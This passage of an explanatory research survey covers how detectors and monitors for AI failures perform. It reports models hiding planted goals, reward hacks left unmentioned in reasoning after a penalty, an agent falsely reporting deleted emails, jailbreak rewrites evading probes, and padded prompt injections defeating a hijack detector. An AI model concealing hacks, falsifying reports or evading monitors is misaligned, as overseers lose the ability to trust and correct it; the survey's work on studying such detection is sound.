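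These choices greatly affected how easily an AI investigator found the behaviour. Averaged across its tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. The best tool overall, which prompted the model to continue many varied pieces of raw text, reached 86.6% on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat.

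Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of these groups future models will resemble. A high score on one group is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on a model whose aim arose by accident. A low score is more useful, because if a tool can't find a behaviour that somebody deliberately planted, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere.

Some of the successes also relied on traces of the training. When one tool made the model that favours Anthropic researchers write the user's side of conversations, the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic. This helped the investigator identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model that had developed the same favouritism without such training data might not produce these users. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training tends to change a small and readable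 part of a model's internals, which may make their models easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

The problem of role-play applies here too, since the AuditBench models learned to play a fictional assistant and may treat concealment as part of the role. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that many models confessed before the training against confession, which suggests that they were aware of their behaviours. It makes sense to check at that stage, because the later training removes this evidence. The confessions are less convincing for models trained on documents, which could repeat a description of themselves without having any aim. This doubt matters a great deal for a detector that is supposed to recognise an intention to deceive, but not much for testing whether a tool can find the planted behaviour, because the training record provides the answer.

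### Do planted bugs stand in for natural ones?

Researchers who study ordinary errors also plant many of their examples. *Tricky²* (2026) adds bugs written by language models to programs that already contain human mistakes. The paper describes natural model-written bugs as preferable but infeasible to collect at scale, partly because there is little information about which code came from a model.

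In an early example of the practice, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one, so the people rating the critiques knew what to look for. They also asked the contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural bugs in a second test set. They were also harder for people to find, partly because the second set contained only bugs that a person had already caught. McAleese and colleagues listed the difference between inserted and natural errors as a key limitation.

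More recently, Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found the opposite with simpler planted bugs. Twelve models reviewed code that describes computer chips. For 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a real mistake by a code-writing model, and a version with one automatic change, such as a swapped operator. The combined results were:

| | Test with real bugs | Test with planted bugs |
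|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct versions rejected | 22% | 21% |

Reviewers appeared about three times less likely to miss planted bugs than models' real mistakes, but their rate of false alarms hardly changed. Mahmud suggests that this is because an automatic change alters one visible symbol, whereas a model's own mistake is surrounded by code written to look right. The real mistakes came from a single family of models, so the gap could be different for other models.

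Planted errors can therefore be harder or easier to find than natural ones, depending on who plants them and how. Researchers would need natural cases of strategic deception with reliable labels to make the same comparison for hidden goals, and Smith and colleagues say such cases are missing. For now, nobody can measure whether planted goals are easier to find than goals that arise on their own.

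Labels for natural bugs need checking as well. In six of Mahmud's original 120 pairs, the version labelled buggy worked correctly and failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Half of the apparent misses came from these six pairs and were actually correct judgements. Mahmud removed the six pairs before calculating the main results.

Labelling may also explain part of a much larger gap in another study. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) scored models that review code by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. But the planted examples were much shorter, with a median of 5 lines against 117 for the real ones. The labels for the real bugs were also crude, because they came automatically from whatever code each fix had changed, and the fixes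 often included reformatting and other tidying. On a separate benchmark of 50 real code changes with a human-curated list of issues, the same model scored 0.364. The two sets of real code differ in other ways too, but the score of 0.066 probably depends as much on the labels as on the model's ability to find bugs.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of planted bugs, because it suggests they are not obviously artificial. It asked judges whether each bug had occurred naturally or a language model had inserted it, and found no evidence that experts could reliably tell. But a bug can look natural to an expert and still be easier for a model to find than a natural one, and Mahmud's comparison tests that more directly.

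Using only natural errors would create a different problem, because researchers can count only the errors somebody has found. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that a human annotator had rated flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person reviewed flawless-rated answers without the critic's help, the figure was 6%.

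The same limit affects OpenAI's later code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* as a replacement for methods not suitable for practical deployment. They report that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a rough measure of precision, since a programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a needless one. They measured recall on issues that people had already identified, so a reviewer could score perfectly and still miss every bug that people had missed. If it found a new bug, somebody would have to check whether it was real.

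## What happens to accuracy when the failure can react to the detector?

A detector's recall depends on the mix of failures. Installing a detector usually doesn't change the mix of ordinary errors much, so recall on last month's errors is a fair guide to recall on next month's. A system that can react to the detector may change the mix, most likely towards failures the detector misses. The earlier recall figure would then describe failures that have largely stopped happening.

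### Average-case and worst-case error

Average-case error is the expected loss under one fixed distribution of cases, P. Worst-case error is the highest expected loss under any distribution Q in the set S that an opponent can choose from:

average-case error = E_P[loss]

worst-case error = max over Q in S of E_Q[loss]

If the loss is 1 for a missed failure and 0 for a caught one, the expected loss is the miss rate, or 1 minus recall.

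Suppose failures can take two routes. A detector catches 95% of those on route A but only 10% of those on route B, and 95% of failures take route A. Then

recall = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.91

An opponent that learns about the gap can send everything along route B, which lowers recall to 0.10 even though the detector hasn't changed. A natural shift would usually do less damage. If route B's share doubled to 10% for some unrelated reason, recall would still be about 0.87. Natural shifts can also be large, but they aren't aimed at the gap.

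An ordinary test could easily hide the problem. In a sample of 200 failures, only about ten would take route B, and the detector would miss about nine of those, along with about ten on route A. The two groups of misses would look equally important unless someone sorted them by route. The AUROC could also look excellent, because it averages over all the failures in the test.

A second detector might catch 80% of failures on both routes, with the same false positive rate. It does worse than the first on average but far better in the worst case. The first detector catches more failures as long as fewer than about 18% of them take route B. A developer checking for invented citations would probably prefer the first, while one worried about sabotage might well prefer the second.

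The worst case also depends heavily on what goes into S. If S contains every conceivable failure, nearly every detector has a worst-case recall of zero, because some failure leaves no trace it can detect. If the opponent can use route B only half the time, perhaps because it doesn't suit every purpose, recall is 0.525. Recall is the same if the opponent knows about both routes but picks at random because it doesn't know which is safer. So a claim that a detector is robust means little until somebody specifies what the opponent knows and can do. Even with a recall of 0.10, the chance of catching the opponent at least once grows if it has to act many times.

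### Do two detectors help?

A natural response is to run a second detector and investigate whenever either one raises an alarm. A failure then gets through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two detectors each miss 20% of failures and their misses are independent, both miss 4% of failures (0.2 × 0.2). If the second detector misses 70% of the failures that the first one missed, both miss 14%. If they miss exactly the same failures, both miss 20%, and the second detector catches nothing the first one missed. The combined miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and we can't work it out from the two separate miss rates alone. Adding the second detector also increases false alarms. Two detectors with false positive rates of 10% each have a combined rate of 19% if their false alarms are independent.

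Misses are probably not independent even for ordinary errors, because some errors are harder for every detector. Suppose each detector misses 5% of the easy half of failures and 35% of the hard half. Each misses 20% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each half, both detectors miss

0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.35² ≈ 0.063

That is more than 1.5 times the simple product. The overlap gets worse when both detectors read the same signal. Semantic entropy and the probes that predict it both miss falsehoods that a model repeats consistently, so combining them would catch few of those. Adding a checker that consults an outside database might help more, even if it were less accurate on its own.

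Independence between detectors is not enough against an opponent. If 4% of failures get past both detectors, an opponent that can find one such failure and repeat it will evade both every time. Independence makes such failures rarer, which may make them harder to find. The computer scientist Fred Schneider made a similar point about replicated servers. Running several copies of a service protects against hardware faults, which tend to affect the copies independently, but an attack that works against one copy works against every identical copy.

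### Long prompts and rewritten attacks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the same probes against a natural shift in the inputs and against attacks rewritten to evade them. The opponent here is a user who wants the model's help, not the model itself. Harmful requests are hard to catch without also flagging legitimate ones, because they closely resemble questions about defending a system and somewhat resemble everyday coding questions.

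The team deliberately tested the probes on data unlike what they had trained on:

| Data | Training | Choosing the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Innocent short questions about security | yes | no | yes |
| Innocent multi-turn conversations about security | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary requests inside very long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
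| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Attacks using published jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Newly rewritten attacks | no | no | yes |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, threshold-selection and test sets, and even the familiar categories changed a little between sets. The ordinary requests used for training came from one Google product. Those used to choose the threshold came from another and included no coding, while those used for testing were all coding requests.

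To choose the threshold, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on innocent security questions. That makes sense for a product whose users are nearly all innocent, but the miss rates below partly reflect the resulting threshold.

Long prompts were a serious problem for the existing designs. The ordinary long requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code from public repositories. An attention probe, one of the standard designs, averages scores across all the tokens using learned weights. Suppose it gives each of 100 harmful tokens 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones get about 94% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they get under 2%, so they barely affect the average.

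The fix was to average over only ten neighbouring tokens at a time and use the highest result:

score = max over windows of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its weight, and each sum covers one window of ten tokens. The harmful part is now weighed only against nearby tokens, however long the prompt is. But taking a maximum means that longer prompts have more chances of a false alarm. If each innocent window had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt with 900,000 windows would set off an alarm about 59% of the time. The false-alarm rate per window therefore has to be very low on ordinary text.

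These are some of the results:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
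| Probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention probe scored by its highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% |

The new design cut the share of missed long attacks from 87.9% to 3.0% without any long training examples. Training the older attention probe on long examples as well worked about equally well but raised the training cost 22-fold. Once the researchers knew about the problem, they could solve it either way, because they could describe what would change, build test data with it and redesign the probe, and because ordinary users did not respond by writing a different kind of long prompt.

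The same redesign barely lowered the miss rate for rewritten attacks, from 43.4% to 42.5%. Some other designs with similar overall error missed fewer of these attacks, and one missed 23%, but many of the study's error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite recent work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and may be impossible.

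The rewritten attacks were a fairly undemanding test of adaptation. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each known attack once, and an automated rater checked that the model's response was still harmful. An earlier version gave the rewriting model feedback on whether it had succeeded and let it try again, but this did not work significantly better. A more persistent or better-informed attacker might cause more misses, so it is safer to treat these miss rates as a lower bound on the worst case than as an estimate of it.

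The detector in the bottom row of the table missed only 3.9% of rewritten attacks, but it also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts and 70% of innocent multi-turn conversations about security. Its low miss rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

The study's overall weighted error also obscures how often detectors miss rewritten attacks. The probe with ten-token windows had an overall error of 2.64%, mostly because it seldom flagged ordinary requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, had a lower overall error of 2.21% but still missed about a third of the rewritten attacks.

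### The cascade

The researchers also combined the probe with a language model. The probe scores every request. If the score is very low the request goes through, if it is very high the system flags it, and if it falls in between, the language model decides:

| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| At or below τ₁ | Allow |
| Between τ₁ and τ₂ | Ask the language model |
| At or above τ₂ | Flag |

The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of requests gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, and one cascade beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. The error rose when the language model was consulted more often than in the best setting, presumably because it started to overrule the probe on requests the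 probe had judged correctly.

A cascade works best when the requests the probe gets wrong have middling scores. That is a reasonable hope for ordinary cases, since a request that resembles both attacks and innocent questions should score in the middle. But an attack that the probe confidently scores as innocent never reaches the language model, so the second detector can't correct the mistake. Running both detectors on every request would avoid this, but would require the language model's full compute each time. On rewritten attacks, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. If those misses were independent, the pair would miss about 9%, but if every attack that fooled Flash also fooled the probe, the pair would still miss 20.7%.

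We can't carry these figures over to a model with a hidden goal. Users may be able to see whether a request got through, try again and tell other people what worked. A model in normal use often gets no such feedback. But a probe for hidden goals reads the activations of the system it is supposed to catch, and further training can change those activations.

### Can a failure react without intending to?

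In the Gemini study, an optimiser found a gap in the scoring rule without any intention to do so. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for rewriting attacks. In this system, a language model repeatedly revises a program and builds on the versions that score best. The scoring rule counted a missing response as a successful attack, so the search sometimes favoured prompts that crashed the server. The researchers changed the rule to count a missing response as a failure.

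Reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent, can have a similar effect on a detector. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring, rose by 26%, while words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

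A detector that relied on the model mentioning its hacks could therefore have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of how many hacks there were, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a small improvement while the problem got worse. Counting hacking-related words would have been even more misleading.

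The model doesn't need to have planned any of this. Suppose it mentions some of its hacks and not others, roughly at random. The penalty lowers the reward only for the hacks it mentions, so training makes silent hacks relatively more common. In this run, the odds of a silent hack against a mentioned one rose from about 1:8 to about 4:7. As in adaptive evasion, the change happened because silent hacks avoided the penalty, but the selection came from the training process, and the figures don't show whether the model aimed to avoid the penalty.

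Google also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change. The evidence is limited because the main run was small, wasn't part of any production model, and was done before anyone decided to study it. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

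Written reasoning can be uninformative for other reasons. According to the Alignment Forum post *why do models task game*, models that misreport their work often show no sign of planning to deceive. A typical one writes only that it will summarise what it has done. The post does not settle how much of this misreporting is intentional and how much is a habit that happens to mislead. It also reports that models which cheat more on agent tasks tend to make up plausible answers to impossible questions more often. That is weak evidence that one tendency causes both behaviours, though differences between developers could also explain the pattern.

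A model might also deliberately leave things out of its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. Having this ability doesn't show that the model uses it, but it does make clean reasoning weaker evidence of honest behaviour. More generally, the UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

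Error detectors can have the same problem if developers train against them. If developers penalise a model for each invented fact that a probe flags, the model may learn to invent fewer facts, as intended, or to invent them in ways that the probe misses and that therefore go unpenalised. An ordinary error can thus start to react to its detector once the detector's output affects training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which might help to distinguish these two outcomes for the model.

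Keeping a detector out of training removes the direct pressure on a model to evade it, but using the detector to choose which model to release still favors models that evade it. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all with the same hidden flaw, discards any that the detector flags, and releases one that passes. If the detector independently catches each version with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one passes and the developer releases a flawed model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

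### What is possible in principle?

A few theorems address whether any detection method can work. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, define a "world" as a set of true statements. The detector has a list of possible worlds, but the list doesn't mark which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model can produce a given statement. After each step it guesses whether the model hallucinates, which here means that the model can produce at least one false statement. The detector succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct.

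They proved that this is possible exactly when a learner could use the same true statements to work out which world is real. That task was already known as language identification in the limit, and it is impossible for most collections of worlds. A standard example shows why, using the whole numbers as the statements. In one world every number is "true", and for each n there is another world in which only the numbers from 1 to n are. The model can produce every number, so it hallucinates in every world except the first.

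An adversary can now keep the detector from ever settling:

1. List 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector guesses that the model does not hallucinate. It must guess this at some point, since every number might be true.
2. Repeat the numbers already on the list until the detector guesses that the model does hallucinate. It must guess this too, since there might be no more true numbers.
3. Continue with new numbers and go back to the first step.

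The list eventually includes every number, so the model does not hallucinate, but the guesses never stop changing. Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number. Detection is possible in that example, because the smallest number on the list eventually identifies the world, but this mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

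Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds if the detector also gets false statements with correct labels. It can then report a hallucination as soon as it sees a statement labeled "false" that the model can produce. The list eventually reaches such a statement if there is one, and the detector never raises an alarm otherwise.

The impossibility result holds even for a detector with unlimited computing power and perfect data, but it covers only detectors that learn from true statements alone and have no other signal. It therefore doesn't apply to Obeso and colleagues' probes, which learned from labelled inventions, or to a citation checker, which can look things up. The positive result guarantees success only eventually, with no limit on how many labels that takes and no sign that the detector has got there. It also assumes that every statement is clearly true or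 false and that the labels are never wrong.

The setting also differs from real language models in that it has no prompts, and the verdict is about the whole model rather than a particular answer. A real model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sentence, so if "able to produce" means any probability above zero, practically every model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether hallucinations exceed some chosen density instead, which would be closer to what developers want to know. Finally, the adversary may choose the world and the order of the list, but the set of statements the model can produce stays fixed, so the positive result does not cover a model that changes in response to the detector.

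The proof with labels would work for truth or any other property of statements that somebody could label reliably in every case. But Smith and colleagues say researchers lack reliable labels for deception, and whether a statement is deceptive also depends on who is making it and why.

### Detecting a planted flaw

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an opponent who plants a backdoor, a change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, the trigger. They define detection as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

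1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can read the complete function and try it on other inputs.

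This is close to a worst case because the attacker chooses nearly everything except the trigger, which is random. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could pick the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. The attacker must also choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a backdoored function and remove the backdoor, and the defender could not tell which of the two functions had been altered.

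With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of yes and no answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. Detection becomes nearly certain when the change is rare compared with 1/d.

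The defence predicts what the function should answer on the suspicious input from its answers on a sample of other inputs. Suppose d is 10 and the attacker has changed one input in a million. With a sample of 999 inputs, a known method predicts the answer with an error rate of at most 1%, and there is about a 0.1% chance that the sample includes an altered input. If the prediction disagrees with the function's answer, the input is probably the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

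A defender with realistic computing power can still detect backdoors efficiently in any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples, and in some classes that can't. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, detection takes no longer than running the tree once. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, some planted flaws are undetectable to any such defender, even one who can read the whole model.

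Large language models are far from the favourable cases. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of adjustable parameters, so for a model with billions of them the guarantee would cover only changes that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. Some hidden aims, such as the constant flattery planted in AuditBench, affect behaviour much more often than that. When an aim arises during ordinary training, there is also no clean original version of the model to serve as the baseline in the game. The assumption that the trigger is random may be the hardest to defend, because a strategic model could misbehave only where it predicts the detector will fail. The negative result shows only that undetectable flaws can exist, not that ordinary training tends to produce them.

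A defender may also be able to remove a flaw without detecting it. Christiano and colleagues describe a 2022 result by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and others that lets the defender modify a suspect model so that its backdoor no longer works. The proof assumes the model is smooth, meaning that small changes to the input have only small effects on the output. A 2024 result by Goldwasser and a different team lets the defender replace a suspect answer with one that is accurate on average, without determining whether the original was bad. The efficient methods in the 2024 work cover functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial.

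Averaging several answers does something comparable for ordinary errors, since it removes arbitrary variation without identifying any particular mistake. Language models don't fit either set of assumptions well. Adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer, so a model that was smooth in this sense would often be wrong. Removing a possible flaw without detecting it also leaves the developer unsure whether it existed, and so whether to worry about other models from the same training process.

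## What do alarms and silence mean when failures are rare or common?

An alarm makes it more likely that a case is a failure, and silence makes it less likely. The resulting probability also depends on the base rate, so the same alarm can be nearly conclusive where failures are common and almost certainly false where they are rare.

### Precision at different base rates

Suppose a share π of cases are failures, and a detector has recall r and false positive rate f. It correctly flags a share rπ of all cases and wrongly flags a share f(1 − π). By Bayes' rule, its precision is therefore:

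precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

With a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02, a million cases give these results:

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 200,000 | 100 |
| Failures flagged | 180,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 16,000 | 19,998 |
| Precision | 92% | 0.45% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But when there are 9,999 failure-free cases for every failure, false alarms on even 2% of them far outnumber the failures it catches.

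The same rule is simpler in odds:

odds of failure after an alarm = (r ÷ f) × odds before

The likelihood ratio, r ÷ f, is 45 here. An alarm turns odds of 1 to 4 into 45 to 4, and odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 222. Alarms about the rare failure are nearly always false, but they are still informative, because the flagged cases are 2% of the total and contain 90% of the failures. This helps if someone can check the flagged cases easily.

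*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) shows that for at least half of a detector's alarms to be right, its likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false positive rate) must be at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. That minimum is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 9,999 at 1 in 10,000. Since recall can't exceed 1, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate. The paper examines the tools that US courts use to predict violent re-arrest before trial. Their likelihood ratios are roughly 2 to 6, but a base rate of 3% would require about 32. The same bound applies to any yes-or-no test.

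Better recall hardly improves precision when failures are this rare. In the example with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, perfect recall would raise precision from 0.45% to 0.50%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 0.89%.

The classic statement of the problem comes from computer security. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving about ten entries, would mean 2 intrusions among 100,000 events of ten entries each. The results for a detector are:

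| False positive rate | Recall | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 2% |

Even a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce a hundred false alarms for every two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than recall, limits how useful an intrusion detection system can be, and that at least some kinds of detector needed much improvement. The traffic figures were assumed rather than measured, but even ten times as many intrusions would raise the precision in the last row to only about 17%.

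### Hijacked agents

Recent tests of AI monitors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines agents that read an email or web page and follow instructions an attacker planted there. The detectors search for signs of this in the record of the agent's tool use. In eleven evaluations of such detectors, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

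One of the team's detectors was a simple statistical model that used the choice of tools and the general shape of the session. It had an AUROC of 0.879, and at a threshold fixed in training it had a recall of 77.1% and a false positive rate of 19.2%. If 2% of sessions are hijacks, its precision is 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% are hijacks, its precision is 0.4%. Another model, which used the order of the tool calls, caught fewer hijacks (68.2%) but wrongly flagged only 4.5% of the other sessions, so its precision when 2% of sessions are hijacks is about three times as high.

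Precision also depends on how difficult the failure-free cases are. The simple detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. At the same 2% base rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

Abbasi and colleagues saw an even larger difference with AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on one benchmark and 31.3% on another. Its recall was almost the same on both, but at a 2% base rate its precision would be 32% on the first and 5.4% on the second. Even a developer who knows the base rate therefore needs to measure false alarms on their own traffic.

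### False reports by agents

Rare failures require strict thresholds, and a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at those thresholds. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps, and added pressures such as a message from an apparent authority or a tool that fails. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A language model compared each report with the record of what had happened, and labelled the report as falsification if the record contradicted an explicit claim in it, whatever the agent's intent.

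The team then ran transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. On real runs by Gemini models, the probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the falsified runs with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. There were only 37 falsified runs, so the true recall at the 2% setting could plausibly be from about 41% to 71%.

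These two rates also have different units, since recall is per run and the false positive rate is per turn. A run averages 16 turns, so if false alarms on different turns were independent, a 2% rate per turn would set off at least one alarm in 28% of honest runs. The real figure is probably much lower. If the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole runs, it implies that a threshold with 56.8% recall can flag at most about 4.9% of honest runs.

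Even within this one benchmark, the base rate varied a lot between models. The judge found falsification in about 20% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and in under 2% of GPT-6 Astra's. If the probe had a recall of 56.8% and a false positive rate of 4.9% on both models, about 74% of its alarms would be correct for Gemini and 17% for GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-6 Astra falsifies less often.

### Rare errors

Ordinary errors can be rare too. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that check whether references in scientific papers are genuine. Their main test set contained 1,119 references, of which about 54% were false. They argue that 2% is more realistic for papers submitted to a conference. Zhao and colleagues' lowest estimate for scientific papers was 0.2%, and the best model in *GhostCite* got 14% of its references wrong. The formula gives these precisions for some of the checkers:

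| Checker | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 54% | At 14% | At 2% | At 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 92% | 61% | 16% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 87% | 49% | 11% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% | 25% | 4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 71% | 25% | 4% | 0.4% |

On the test set, 71% of GPT-5.1's flags were correct, but only about 4% would be if 2% of references were false. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best precision in the table even though it misses more than half of the false references. Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised its recall considerably but did not improve its precision, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database didn't list it. These are older models, and newer ones may well do better, but they would need very low false positive rates for most of their flags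 to be correct when false references are rare.

Most of the false references in the test were synthetic, so the recall figures may not carry over exactly to those found in practice. The false references also included real works cited with a wrong detail, such as the wrong conference, which some people wouldn't count as false.

A natural shift can also raise the false positive rate. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. Kim and colleagues found that models with earlier training cutoffs tend to flag whatever is unfamiliar, so a checker like this gets worse as new papers are published.

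False flags are more likely when a checker is applied to whole papers instead of single references. If a paper has 40 genuine references and the checker wrongly flags each with a probability of 5%, independently, the chance of at least one false flag is 87%. A conference that investigated every flagged paper would therefore investigate most papers of this length, even if all their references were genuine.

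Rarity lowers precision, whereas a strategic failure can lower recall however common it is. Abbasi and colleagues' results show both effects in one detector. The detector relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, some of which the attacker writes. When the researchers added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted instructions, recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still work on an agent.

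People can usually find out how common an ordinary error is. An editor can estimate the base rate by checking a few hundred references by hand, or raise it by asking authors to run the checker before they have removed the obvious mistakes. Nobody has a comparable estimate for hidden goals, so a developer can calculate a detector's precision for an assumed base rate but not its actual precision.

### What does silence show?

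When failures are rare, silence on a single case is nearly always right, mostly because there are so few failures to miss. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a broken detector that never raised an alarm would be right in about 99.99% of cases. The detector with a recall of 0.90 does better, because its silence lowers the chance of a failure from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 98,000. Axelsson pointed out that the probability that a silent case contains no failure stays close to 100% whatever the recall, so it is a poor way to compare detectors.

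Silence over many cases can be more informative, since a system that keeps misbehaving gives the detector many chances. If the detector catches each act with probability r, independently, then

P(at least one of n acts caught) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

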